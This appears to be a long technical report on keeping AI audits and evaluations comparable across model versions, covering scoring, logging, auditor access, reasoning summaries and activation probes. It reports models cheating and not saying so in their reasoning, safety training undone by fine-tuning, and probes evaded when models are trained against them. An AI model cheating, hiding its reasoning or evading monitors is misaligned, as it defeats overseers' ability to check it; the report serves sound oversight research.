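If a model gets an item right half the time, two independent answers have a 50% chance of being both right or both wrong. If it gets the item right 4% of the time, that chance is about 92%. Agreement of 92% can therefore occur without any change in the model. This calculation is approximate because the published files contain one answer per question and the new ones contain five.

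Some smaller differences remained, mostly for Pythia. The researchers suspected the serving software but could not separate its effect from those of numerical precision, the tokenizer and other possible causes.

### Why a per-token score can change meaning

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower is better. A program gives the model a fixed text and finds the probability *p*ᵢ that the model assigned to each token that actually came next. It then computes the total loss:

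*L* = −Σᵢ ln *p*ᵢ.

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, but testers can average over tokens or over words:

perplexity per token = exp(*L*/*N*_tokens)

perplexity per word = exp(*L*/*N*_words).

Batzner and colleagues compared two programs. The one that comes with GPTQ, a method for compressing models, averages over tokens, while the one that uses EleutherAI's harness averages over words. They report that both programs produce the same total loss on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

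| Model | Perplexity per token | Perplexity per word | Tokens per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 10.86 | 12.29 | 1.05 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.47 | 8.79 | 1.28 |

The last column follows from the other two. The logarithm of the first perplexity is *L*/*N*_tokens and that of the second is *L*/*N*_words. Dividing the second by the first cancels *L*:

*N*_tokens/*N*_words = ln(perplexity per word)/ln(perplexity per token).

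This gives 2.174/1.699 = 1.28 for Llama-2-7B and 2.509/2.385 = 1.05 for OPT-6.7B. A tester can check these ratios by counting the tokens and words. If the counts give a different ratio, the two programs did not compute the same loss.

Llama's tokenizer splits the same text into about 22% more tokens than OPT's, which lowers its per-token perplexity for the same total loss. OPT's perplexity is twice as high as Llama's per token, but only 1.4 times as high per word. Llama predicts the text better by either measure, but the per-token figures exaggerate its lead.

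The same thing can happen between two versions of one model. Suppose a successor to Llama-2-7B has the same total loss on WikiText, but its new tokenizer produces 1.35 times as many tokens, as Claude Opus 4.7's does for some texts. The successor predicts the text no better, and its perplexity per word is still 8.79, but its perplexity per token falls to exp(1.699/1.35) = 3.52.

The simplest protection is to store the total loss, the numbers of tokens, words and bytes, and a hash of the text. A later reader can then calculate the average loss per token, word or byte. Prices and other token-based figures also need a measure alongside them that doesn't depend on the tokenizer, such as the cost of the whole task.

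### Keeping outputs so that old runs can be rescored

Testers often correct a scoring rule after finding a mistake in it. If they kept the old model's answers as well as its scores, they can apply the new rule to those answers without running the model again, which may no longer be possible. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026), for example, compares an earlier scorer with a stricter one on the same stored answers from three versions of a Qwen model.

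Each score should also identify the version of the scorer that produced it. In *SWE-PROOF*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) did this while building a benchmark of programming tasks with mathematically checked solutions. Every item had to pass up to thirteen checks, and the code for those checks went through hundreds of versions in five weeks. They recorded which code produced each of 48,227 outcomes. When they tightened a check, they could find the outcomes that depended on the old definition, and they rederived 102 of them. These outcomes concern the quality of the test items, but the same method works for a model's scores.

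Ma and colleagues also don't store the final decision on whether an item belongs in the benchmark. A program works it out from the recorded outcomes each time someone reads the data, so the decision always agrees with the checks. Testers can do the same with a headline score by storing each item's score and calculating the average when someone asks for it.

A file name is not enough to identify a scorer, because someone can change the file without renaming it. *EnvOS* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, describes rerunning a scorer with a known hash on 82 stored attempts, but one of its earlier audits had recorded only the scorer's file path. Running the current file can show whether the earlier result is reproducible now, but not which version of the scorer produced it.

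For coding agents, the scorer also includes the environment in which the tests run. Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, took 1,929 stored evaluations from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which a coding agent repeatedly modifies itself and is tested on programming tasks. They reran the tests on each stored patch (a proposed change to a program) six times, without needing the model that had written it. In 23 cases (1.2%), the original verdict differed from all six new ones, and seven of these disagreements did not recur on a second computer. The best agent and the ranking of the system's three variants stayed the same.

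In another experiment, Ding and colleagues tested patches without internet access, using only the software packages that the benchmark's own solution needed. Six of 15 patches that the benchmark had previously accepted failed because they used other packages, and all six passed once those packages were available. These failures show why the archive should include copies of the required packages and a hash of the test environment along with the patch. The researchers deliberately chose tasks where patches might fail this way, so the experiment doesn't measure how common the problem is.

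If the scorer influenced what happened during a run, rescoring the stored record cannot show what would have happened under a different scorer. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses test results to decide which agents to develop further, so different verdicts early on could have led to different agents. Ding and colleagues kept the recorded history fixed, so they could not test this. The same problem arises when an agent gets three attempts at a question. If the old scorer wrongly rejected the first answer, the stored run contains later attempts that a correct scorer would have prevented.

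The most useful archive contains the raw requests and responses before the adapter translates them, including any reasoning text the provider returned. Activations need a separate record that names the exact model.

### Tamper evidence and privacy

An investigator also needs to know whether anyone has changed the records. Every Eval Ever can store a checksum and the number of rows for each file of individual results. This reveals accidental damage, but someone who can change both the file and its checksum can hide the change.

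A hash chain makes this harder. The operator computes a hash for each entry from the entry itself and the hash before it:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ).

Changing an old entry changes its hash and every hash after it. If the operator sends the latest hash to an outside auditor each day, the auditor can later detect any change to the entries that hash covers. The auditor still can't tell whether the operator recorded every event or whether the entries were true when the operator wrote them. Corrections should be new entries in the chain, because even adding a "retracted" label to an old entry would change its hash.

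Operators may also have to delete personal data, which would break a chain that includes the conversations themselves. They can avoid this by storing the text separately and putting only its hash in the chain. Since someone could guess a short message and check the guess against the hash, the operator should combine each message with a secret random value before hashing it. Deleting both the message and the random value then leaves the chain intact. The log still shows that there was a message and when, but nobody can rescore the message. Test items without personal data don't have this problem, so testers can keep the answers to them indefinitely.

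### Article 12 and the logging standards

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications to the system, and help the provider and the organisation using the system to monitor it. The requirement applies to the system as a whole, which may contain a general-purpose model from another company.

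This duty was originally due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

Articles 19 and 26 of the Act require providers and the organisations using their systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. Six months is short for comparing versions, because a company that deletes its logs after that can't compare this December's incidents with last December's.

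Article 12 also leaves most of the content of the logs open. NHTSA's rule for vehicle recorders defines each data element, with its range and accuracy, while Article 12 mainly states what the logs are for. Two companies could both comply with Article 12 and still produce logs too different to compare.

Two standards are meant to add more detail. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard, covers event logging in AI systems. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes it as a set of common capabilities and requirements with a supporting information model, for use alongside a risk management system. The European standard prEN 18229-1 also covers logging and is mainly for organisations that sell AI systems or put them into service.

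Neither standard was final in June 2026. Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final-draft stage and prEN 18229-1 the enquiry stage, when national standards bodies comment on a draft. The German standards body DIN, in *Artificial intelligence*, refers to the former as "ISO/IEC 24970:2026", which suggests international publication in 2026 but does not confirm it.

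The European versions will take longer. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gives 14 June 2027 as the publication date for the European adoption of the international standard, and its *prEN 18229-1* gives 30 May 2027 for the other standard. If both dates hold, companies whose duties begin in December 2027 will have about six months to adapt their logs to the published texts.

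## Giving auditors the same access to every version

An auditor can report only what the developer lets them see. Suppose one auditor reads a model's full reasoning, and a year later another sees only its successor's answers. The second auditor may report fewer problems even if the successor has just as many. Readers therefore need to know whether auditors had the same access before comparing their audits.

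### What each level of access can answer

Auditors describe their level of access in terms borrowed from software testing. With black-box access, they can send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some information about what happens inside the system, and white-box access adds all of it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines these levels for AI and adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers information about how the developer built and deployed the system.

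| Access | What the auditor can use | A question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Answers to chosen inputs | How often does the system refuse these 500 dangerous requests? |
| Reasoning text | What the model writes before its answer | Did the model lack the ability, or did it refuse or hold back? |
| Log probabilities | How likely each possible next token was | How likely is a harmful answer that never appeared in the sample? |
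| Fine-tuning | Further training on the auditor's examples | Did safety training remove a dangerous ability or only suppress it? |
| Weights, activations and gradients | The model's internal numbers, and how the output would respond to small changes in them | Can an optimised input defeat the safeguards? |
| Outside-the-box information | Training data, code, documents, internal results | Do the developer's own tests agree with its public claims? |

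Researchers define these access levels differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts it as grey-box access and puts reasoning text under black-box access. An audit report should therefore list exactly what the auditor received.

Log probabilities can reveal rare harmful behavior that sampling would likely miss. Suppose a model begins a harmful answer with probability 1 in 10,000. An auditor who samples 1,000 answers has about a 90% chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of seeing no harmful ones. If the API returns the log probability of the first token of the harmful answer, ln(0.0001) ≈ −9.2, the auditor can read the risk from a single response. But many APIs return no log probabilities, and others list only a few candidate tokens, which may not include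 the harmful one. If the model reasons first, the probability also depends on the reasoning it wrote in that run, so the auditor has to average over several runs.

### The argument against output-only audits

Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit needs more than a model's outputs. Queries can reveal a failure but can't rule one out, because there are far too many possible inputs to try them all. For example, an auditor is very unlikely to guess the secret phrase that triggers a backdoor. The auditor's choice of questions also biases the result, and a developer who knows the questions can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

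They also object that an auditor with black-box access can't test the safety filters separately from the model, which matters especially when comparing versions. If a new version refuses dangerous requests more often, the model may have become safer, or the developer may have put a stricter filter in front of the same model. This difference is important because anyone who stole the weights would get the model without the filter.

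With white-box access, auditors can use stronger methods. Gradients show which changes to an input would do most to cause a failure, which a black-box tester has to find by trial and error. Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that a model's refusals normally hide. In several experiments that Casper and colleagues cite, researchers almost entirely undid language models' safety training by fine-tuning them on a small number of harmful examples.

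Auditors could also use activations to look for sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to the user's views. If they can see only outputs, they can compare the model's answers to conservative and liberal users and look for a slant. Access to activations would also let them train a probe to detect the user's politics. If no probe could do this, the model would have no way to tailor its answers to those politics. Auditors can try only some probes, though, so failing to find one that works would be evidence against such tailoring, but not proof.

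Most of the evidence for white-box methods comes from open-weight models. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no external evaluators had piloted white-box access to a closed model.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit. One reason it gives is that black-box tests don't depend on a system's inner workings, so an auditor can repeat them on a successor with a completely different design. Black-box access is therefore the easiest kind to keep constant across versions, though auditors with deeper access can find more.

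### Developers' objections and possible compromises

In 2021, while lobbying on the draft AI Act, Google argued that there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance, such as auditing inputs and outputs, than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

Leaks are a more serious worry. Charnock and colleagues point out that log probabilities can reveal parts of a model's architecture, and that activations and gradients could help an attacker recover some of its parameters. Evaluators often need a version without safety training to measure a model's abilities, and a malicious evaluator could use that version in a cyberattack. An auditor who works for several companies might also carry trade secrets from one to another, though Casper and colleagues reply that employees may pose a greater risk of this, since developers regularly recruit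 from their competitors.

Most of the proposed compromises keep the weights on the developer's servers. With "de facto white-box" access, auditors can run any analysis through an API but can't copy the weights. In another scheme, auditors write and debug their tests on a mock model to which they have full access, and the developer then runs the finished tests on the real one. Auditors can also work at the developer's premises, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors do at nuclear facilities. For information too sensitive to share directly, Brundage and colleagues suggest having an AI system summarise or analyse it for the auditor.

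An API flexible enough for a serious audit might let someone reconstruct the model's parameters from the numbers it returns. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest letting developers object to particular requests and having someone rule on each objection. Each ruling should also apply to later model versions, or the auditor could lose a measurement in the middle of a series.

### How reasoning text changed between versions

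Access to Claude's reasoning changed between model versions while the API looked the same. Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its full reasoning, but the Claude 4 models returned a summary in the same field. Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking* told customers that the models behave differently but that the "API shapes remain exactly the same". AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* lists the same change. Later models return even less by default.

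| Claude models | Reasoning field by default | Most that a setting can return |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.7 | Full reasoning | Full reasoning |
| Claude 4 models up to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | Summary, with more detail in the first few lines | The same summary |
| Opus 4.7 and later, including all Claude 5 models | Empty | Summary |

For Claude 4 models, Anthropic's older documentation offered access to the full reasoning text in rare cases through the sales team. The current page, *Thinking*, states that no display setting returns the raw reasoning, and gives preventing misuse as a reason for summarising it. A different model writes the summaries, so they could change even if the audited model stayed the same. Each reasoning block also includes an encrypted copy of the full text, which customers can send back to continue a conversation but can't read.

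Auditors can't reliably get around this by asking the model to include its reasoning in the answer. Anthropic warns that such a request to several recent models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, may produce a refusal categorized as "reasoning_extraction". A new version may therefore refuse prompts from an old test that ask for the model's internal reasoning.

OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning of its hosted models and provides summaries only on request. The "auto" setting selects the most detailed summariser available for a model, so the same request can produce different kinds of summary from two versions. OpenAI's API drops stored reasoning when another organisation replays it, partly to prevent distillation, the training of one model on another's output. Google's *Gemini thinking*, which covers the Gemini 2.5 and 3 series, describes a summary that is off by default and can be empty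 even when the customer turns it on. An encrypted signature always accompanies the summary.

OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how companies that host its open-weight models can return the raw reasoning, which OpenAI's own hosted models don't provide.

### What a comparable reasoning field requires

To compare reasoning text from two model versions, an auditor needs the reasoning field to be equally complete in both. Full text, a summary and an empty block are not equivalent, and neither are summaries from two different summarisers.

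The text must also have the same relation to the computation behind the answer in every version. Raw reasoning is part of that computation, because the model generates each token, including those in the answer, from the text so far. A summary is another model's description of the reasoning, and the answering model never sees it. An explanation that the model writes after its answer can't have influenced that answer.

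Even raw reasoning can leave out something that influenced the model's answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

The UK AI Security Institute reported a related problem in July 2026. Every model it tested for cheating, which it defines as pursuing a goal by unintended or unauthorised means, attempted to cheat. The models often didn't reason about the cheating in their chain of thought (their reasoning text), and they didn't reliably report it when asked.

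Such omissions can reverse a comparison. Let *c* be the share of runs in which a model cheats, *m* the share of those runs in which its raw reasoning mentions the cheating, and *s* the share of those mentions that survive in the text the auditor receives. If the auditor never mistakes an honest run for cheating, then

observed rate = *c* × *m* × *s*.

The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Cheats (*c*) | Mentions it (*m*) | Survives (*s*) | Observed rate |
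|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, full reasoning | 10% | 60% | 100% | 6% |
| New version, summary | 20% | 40% | 50% | 4% |

The new version cheats twice as often, but the auditor finds a third less cheating in the text.

An auditor who has both the raw text and the summaries can measure *s*. To measure *m*, the auditor needs cases where the true influence is known, such as planted hints, but a model may mention these more or less often than other influences. Where possible, it is safer to count cheating directly, for example by checking which files an agent changed, and to use the reasoning text to find cases to investigate.

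### What outside evaluators have received

Evaluators who work with developers can see more than ordinary customers can. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI gave it access to the final version, the raw chain of thought and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards. OpenAI also provided a guide to setting up its coding harness and answered questions about key safety claims. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post.

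Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models and their chains of thought for its first Frontier Risk Report. The companies could decide which non-public evidence appeared in the public report, but METR says they had no editorial control.

An evaluator who depends on a developer's cooperation can't be sure of getting the same access to the next version. Open-weight models avoid this problem. METR lists its evaluations of DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as having had no company involvement, while most of its evaluations of closed models were partnerships.

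A model may also change between an auditor's early access and its release. The UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 and called it "Opus 4.5 Preview" in its results so readers could distinguish it from the released model. *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* reports that the institute found a substantial gap in ability between the early version of Claude Mythos Preview it first reviewed and the final one.

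### What EU law and the Code of Practice secure

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models under the AI Act. It can also restrict a model's market access and fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026). Article 92 of the Act lets the Commission request access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and appoint independent experts for the evaluation.

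Article 92 gives this power to the Commission, so other auditors can't use it to demand access for themselves. The article also doesn't list the fields a developer must provide for every version.

Developers can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The Code requires signatories to give external evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. It explains "appropriate" by reference to best practice, the state of the art or more innovative methods, but doesn't list what evaluators should get. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels that provide such lists.

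| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Outputs, raw reasoning, training checkpoints, a version without harmlessness training, filters on or off | System prompt, tools, safety measures, filter performance, assertions about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Also log probabilities, sampling controls, fine-tuning and filter responses | Also run-time settings and internal test methods | At least 20 business days |
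| AL3 | Also activations, gradients, custom fine-tuning and direct access to filters | Also full internal reports and details of the training data | More than 20 business days |

They regard AL1 as the minimum under the Code, though they acknowledge that others may interpret the Code differently. The 20 business days come from the Code, which describes that period as appropriate for most evaluations. External evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less.

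Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and AL2 for releases with a large jump in abilities. This saves work, but it can interrupt a series of measurements. An auditor who used log probabilities to test a major release might lose access to them in the next minor update and be unable to repeat the test. To keep versions comparable, developers should give auditors the same minimum access to every version and add deeper access where the risk justifies it.

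### Keeping old versions runnable

Auditors keep inventing tests, and they can compare a new test's results with those of older models only by running it on those models. Suppose a test devised in December 2026 finds that the latest model cheats in 15% of runs. To learn whether this is an improvement, the tester has to give last year's model the same tasks. Stored answers help only if someone happened to ask last year's model the right questions.

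Auditors can quickly lose access to old models. When Facchini repeated the fairness audit after a year, providers had retired two of the four original models and withdrawn a third from the access path used for the first audit. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to keep access to superseded models, so that they can independently replicate earlier results and developers can't report only their best runs.

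Anthropic's promise to preserve old weights solves only part of this problem. *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) covers the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It doesn't promise to keep the models available, because the cost grows roughly in line with the number of models. It also leaves out the rest of the old configuration, such as the filters.

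A developer can keep an old model available for audits without running it continuously. It could load the model for two weeks when an approved auditor asks, or run the auditor's test itself and return the results. The second option would expose less of the model, but the auditor would have to trust the developer to use the right version and settings.

### A minimum access specification

The specification proposed below starts from AL1 and adds what auditors need to compare versions. Neither the AI Act nor the Code requires all of it.

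| Item | What the developer provides for every version |
|---|---|
| Model | The released version under a pinned name, the same weights with filters off, and a version without harmlessness training |
| Requests | The same fields each time, with an error for any unsupported setting |
| Outputs | The complete answer and tool calls, with each filter's decision in a separate field |
| Reasoning | The full raw text and the summary that customers see |
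| Log probabilities | The 20 most likely tokens at each position in the answer |
| Information | System prompt, tools, default settings, safety measures and any changes during the audit |
| Time | At least 20 business days, with enough time on the final version to repeat the main tests |
| Earlier versions | The same access to the predecessor throughout the audit, and to retired models within 30 days of a request |
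| Publication | Permission to publish a list of the access received and of anything missing |

Log probabilities belong to AL2, but the specification includes them because they make small differences between versions much easier to measure. Developers can limit the risk of leaks by providing them through a restricted endpoint with a cap on requests. The specification leaves out activations because a shared format doesn't make them comparable across versions. An auditor who gets activations for one version can still use them and report the findings separately.

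If a developer can't provide one of these items for a new version, the auditor should repeat the analysis of the old version without it. For example, if only summaries are available for the new version, the developer can run the old version's raw reasoning through the same summariser, and the auditor can compare the two sets of summaries. This loses detail, but it helps the auditor avoid mistaking a difference in access for a difference between the models.

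## Recording internal states when each version encodes information differently

An auditor with full access to a model's internals and permission to store anything the model computes can save its activations as easily as its text. But when the next version arrives, the auditor has no reason to think that corresponding activations in the two versions represent the same things.

### What a log of internals would contain

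Researchers usually record the residual stream, a list of numbers for each token that every layer adds to and passes to the next. In Llama-3.1-8B, one of Meta's open-weight models, the list has 4,096 numbers and there are 32 layers. Recording the list after every layer, at two bytes per number, takes 262,144 bytes per token. The recording of a 1,000-token conversation is about 262 megabytes, compared with about 4 kilobytes for its text.

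An auditor who keeps the weights can avoid storing most of this by saving the exact tokens and recomputing the activations when needed, apart from small rounding differences. The log still has to state where in the model and how the activations are taken, because researchers make different choices, which give different numbers even for the same model. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) takes them at the last token of a prompt in the model's chat format. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) averages them over the last eight tokens of the plain text.

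| Log entry | Content | Comparable with the next version? |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Text, chat format and exact tokens | The text is; the tokens only if the tokenizer stays the same |
| Model | Hash of the weights, numerical precision | Identifies the version |
| Location | Layer, token positions, any averaging | By convention only, such as "80% of the way through the layers" |
| Activations | The numbers, or the means to recompute them | No |
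| Reading | The probe's weights, scaling, threshold and score | Only after a new test |
| Basis of the reading | The labelled texts used to fit and test the probe | Yes |

### Why activation 512 has no counterpart

The training objective depends on a model's outputs, not on how its internal numbers are arranged. If you rotated the residual stream of a finished model and adjusted every layer's weights to read and write the rotated numbers, the outputs would be the same, so the objective doesn't favour either arrangement. Some details of the arithmetic do favour certain arrangements, but whether the 512th number represents harmfulness, French or something else depends on accidents such as the random starting weights.

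The order of neurons inside a layer is similarly arbitrary. If someone swaps neurons 512 and 513, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, the model computes exactly what it did before.

The lists often differ in length between models. Among the models that Tsatsos tested, the residual stream has 3,584 numbers in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 5,120 in Qwen2.5-14B, so the 4,500th number in the second has no counterpart in the first. Equal sizes don't help much. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, moved ordinary probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same number of layers and the same width, and the probes did no better than chance.

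A version made by fine-tuning the old one, however, starts with the old arrangement and may keep much of it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron of fine-tuned models with the same neuron in the base model and concluded that fine-tuning reuses the functions that neurons acquired earlier. Activation 512 may therefore keep its role through several small updates and lose it when the developer trains a new base model. An outsider can't tell from the version number whether the new version is a small update or has a new base model.

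### A rotation in two dimensions

A toy model with two activations illustrates the problem. In the old version, the first activation happens to encode whether a prompt is harmful, and the second whether it is in French. A linear probe multiplies each activation in *h* by its weight in *w* and adds the results to get the score *w*·*h*. The weights are *w* = (1, 0), and a positive score means "harmful".

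The new version holds the same information rotated by 90 degrees, *h*′ = *Rh*, where

*R*(*a*, *b*) = (−*b*, *a*).

| Prompt | Old activations *h* | Old probe, old version | New activations *Rh* | Old probe, new version | Probe *Rw*, new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, English | (2, −1) | 2 | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 |
| Harmful, French | (2, 1) | 2 | (−1, 2) | −1 | 2 |
| Harmless, English | (−2, −1) | −2 | (1, −2) | 1 | −2 |
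| Harmless, French | (−2, 1) | −2 | (−1, −2) | −1 | −2 |

On the new version, the old probe flags every English prompt and passes every French one. It now detects the prompt's language, but its output doesn't show this because the scores are still ordinary positive and negative numbers.

The correct probe is *Rw* = (0, 1). Rotating two vectors together preserves their lengths and the angle between them, so (*Rw*)·(*Rh*) = *w*·*h* for every prompt. An auditor who knew *R* could repair the probe exactly, without any labelled examples. In two dimensions, the auditor could find *R* by running one prompt through both versions.

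Real versions differ by more than a rotation. They may have different widths and depths, in which case no rotation maps one onto the other. An update can also shift all the activations in one direction or spread them out, which a rotation can't do because it preserves lengths. The new version may encode distinctions that the old one didn't, or encode an old distinction in a way that no linear probe can read. Whether an old probe still works on the new version therefore has to be tested by experiment.

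### How well old probes survive an update

Duan ran the largest of these experiments. He trained probes on two open-weight models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, to detect harmful prompts, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests that a model should refuse. He then froze the probes, updated the models in twelve ways, and tested every probe again at six layers, which gave 2,520 cases. He measured the AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. A large drop means a loss of at least 0.05, and a probe counts as unusable if its AUC falls below 0.70.

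| Update | Cases | Median change in AUC | Large drop | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, three kinds | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| The same, merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| LoRA fine-tuning of a quantized model | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantization is meant to preserve what the model computes, while fine-tuning is meant to change it, so it isn't surprising that quantization leaves the probes mostly intact and fine-tuning does more damage. The damage also depended heavily on what the probe was meant to detect. Probes for personal information had a large drop in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for probes for requests the model should refuse.

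Tsatsos got a much more encouraging result. He trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them, unchanged, to two successors of each. One was the developer's own chat model, and the other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by training the base model on a stronger model's output. The direction that separates unsafe from safe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUC, which started around 0.9, changed by between −0.011 and +0.027.

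The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Tsatsos trained and first tested his probes on XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts that share the same alarming words. Duan also used XSTest for his probe of requests that a model should refuse, which was by far the most stable of his four. The distinction between safe and unsafe prompts may be robust, and a good result for it is weak evidence about a probe for personal information.

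It is still odd that a rotation of 35 degrees did so little damage. If rotation were the only cause of loss and the two groups of prompts formed equal round clouds, an old probe would keep cos *θ* of the separation between them, or 82% at 35 degrees. On the DeepSeek models, the old probes kept 88% to 98%. In the toy model, a rotation has to move the encoding of harm towards the encoding of French, because there are no other directions. A real model has thousands of dimensions, and part of the rotation can go into directions along which the prompts hardly vary, which doesn't affect the probe. The angle between the old and new directions is therefore a poor guide to whether a probe still works, and Tsatsos recommends testing the probe itself.

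### The threshold fails before the ranking does

AUC only measures how reliably a monitor ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones. To flag prompts, the monitor also needs a threshold, and a model update can make the old threshold inaccurate even when the ranking stays nearly perfect.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set the thresholds of their probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then kept each probe and its threshold fixed across 16 updates between public models, testing two of the updates on a second dataset as well. The share of harmless prompts the probes flagged at least doubled in 10 of the 18 comparisons and fell to half or less in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUC never changed by more than 0.0058, so all 18 would have passed under Duan's criteria.

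A modest shift in scores can make a fixed threshold flag many more harmless prompts. If the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve, a threshold that flags 1% of them lies 2.33 standard deviations above their average. Suppose an update raises every score, for harmful and harmless prompts alike, by 1.3 standard deviations. The ranking of prompts is unchanged, but the threshold is now only 1.03 standard deviations above the harmless average, and about 15% of harmless prompts exceed it. An operator with 10,000 harmless prompts a day would see the number flagged rise from 100 to about 1,500 and might well conclude that users had become more dangerous.

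The operator can correct the threshold with little effort by keeping the harmless prompts that set it, running them through the new version, and moving the threshold to the point that only 1% of them exceed. In the nine comparisons of Shire and Kim's first phase, this brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. The stored prompts can also be used to detect when the rate has changed. A check that estimated the new rate from the average and spread of their scores detected 92% of the cases in which the rate had doubled or halved, and wrongly reported a change that large in about 10% of the others. A check based on AUC detected 2% of the doublings and halvings.

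Resetting the threshold controls the share of harmless prompts that the probe flags, but it doesn't show how many harmful prompts the probe still detects. To measure that, the operator also needs labelled harmful prompts.

### Making the dataset the interface

An auditor can keep the same labeled texts across versions, fit a new linear probe to each version by a stated procedure, and record how well it separates the texts by label. This measure is defined without reference to any particular activation, just as the position of a letter in Parnas's index program is defined without reference to how the text is stored.

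Refitting usually works. Duan retrained probes in 42 of his cases, and the median probe recovered 98% of the AUC that the frozen one had lost, so the information had survived the update but was encoded differently. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes a harsher test, in which researchers fine-tuned models against the probe monitoring them. The models' activations shifted away from a frozen probe, which then failed to detect the harmful signal. Probes that the researchers refitted during fine-tuning rotated by up to about 90 degrees, as in the toy example, and could still detect it.

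An auditor can learn more by running the frozen and refitted probes side by side than by running either alone. If the frozen probe fails and the refitted one succeeds, the encoding has changed. If both fail, the information may be gone from the probed layer, or it may be there in a form that a linear probe can't read.

A probe learns whatever separates the labelled examples in its dataset, which may not be the property named in the label. To check for this, Tsatsos trained a classifier on only the text of the prompts. On XSTest it reached an AUC of 0.73, against 0.88 to 0.93 for the probes, so the probes were detecting something beyond the words. On OR-Bench, a second set of prompts that neither the probes nor the text classifier had trained on, the text classifier reached 0.64 and the probes 0.67 to 0.84. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are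 benign, so to some extent they were detecting the appearance of harm. If probes for two model versions rely on such cues to different degrees, their scores don't measure quite the same thing. Reporting a text-only score next to each probe's score at least indicates how serious this problem might be.

Labels also carry over between models only when they describe the input. The label "this prompt asks for a weapon" is true whichever model receives the prompt, but "this answer is unsafe" depends on what each model wrote. In their safety experiments, Bakker and Louizos had every model answer the same prompts and used a separate model, Llama Guard, to label all the answers by the same rule, so the label for a given prompt could differ between models.

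### Mapping one version onto another

If both versions are available, the auditor can try to find the equivalent of *R*. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new versions, fitted a linear map from the new activations to the old ones, and gave the mapped activations to the frozen probe. In a separate grid of 216 cases, 111 needed repair, and the map repaired all of them. His standard for a repair was fairly low, though, since a probe passed if it regained half of the lost AUC or got back above 0.70.

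Shire and Kim applied a stricter test to such maps: whether the old threshold, applied to mapped activations, would flag harmless prompts at a rate within a factor of 1.5 of its target. One type of map failed in all 27 cases and another in 13 of 27. A map can restore the ranking of the prompts and still leave their scores too high or too low for the old threshold, so the auditor still has to reset it.

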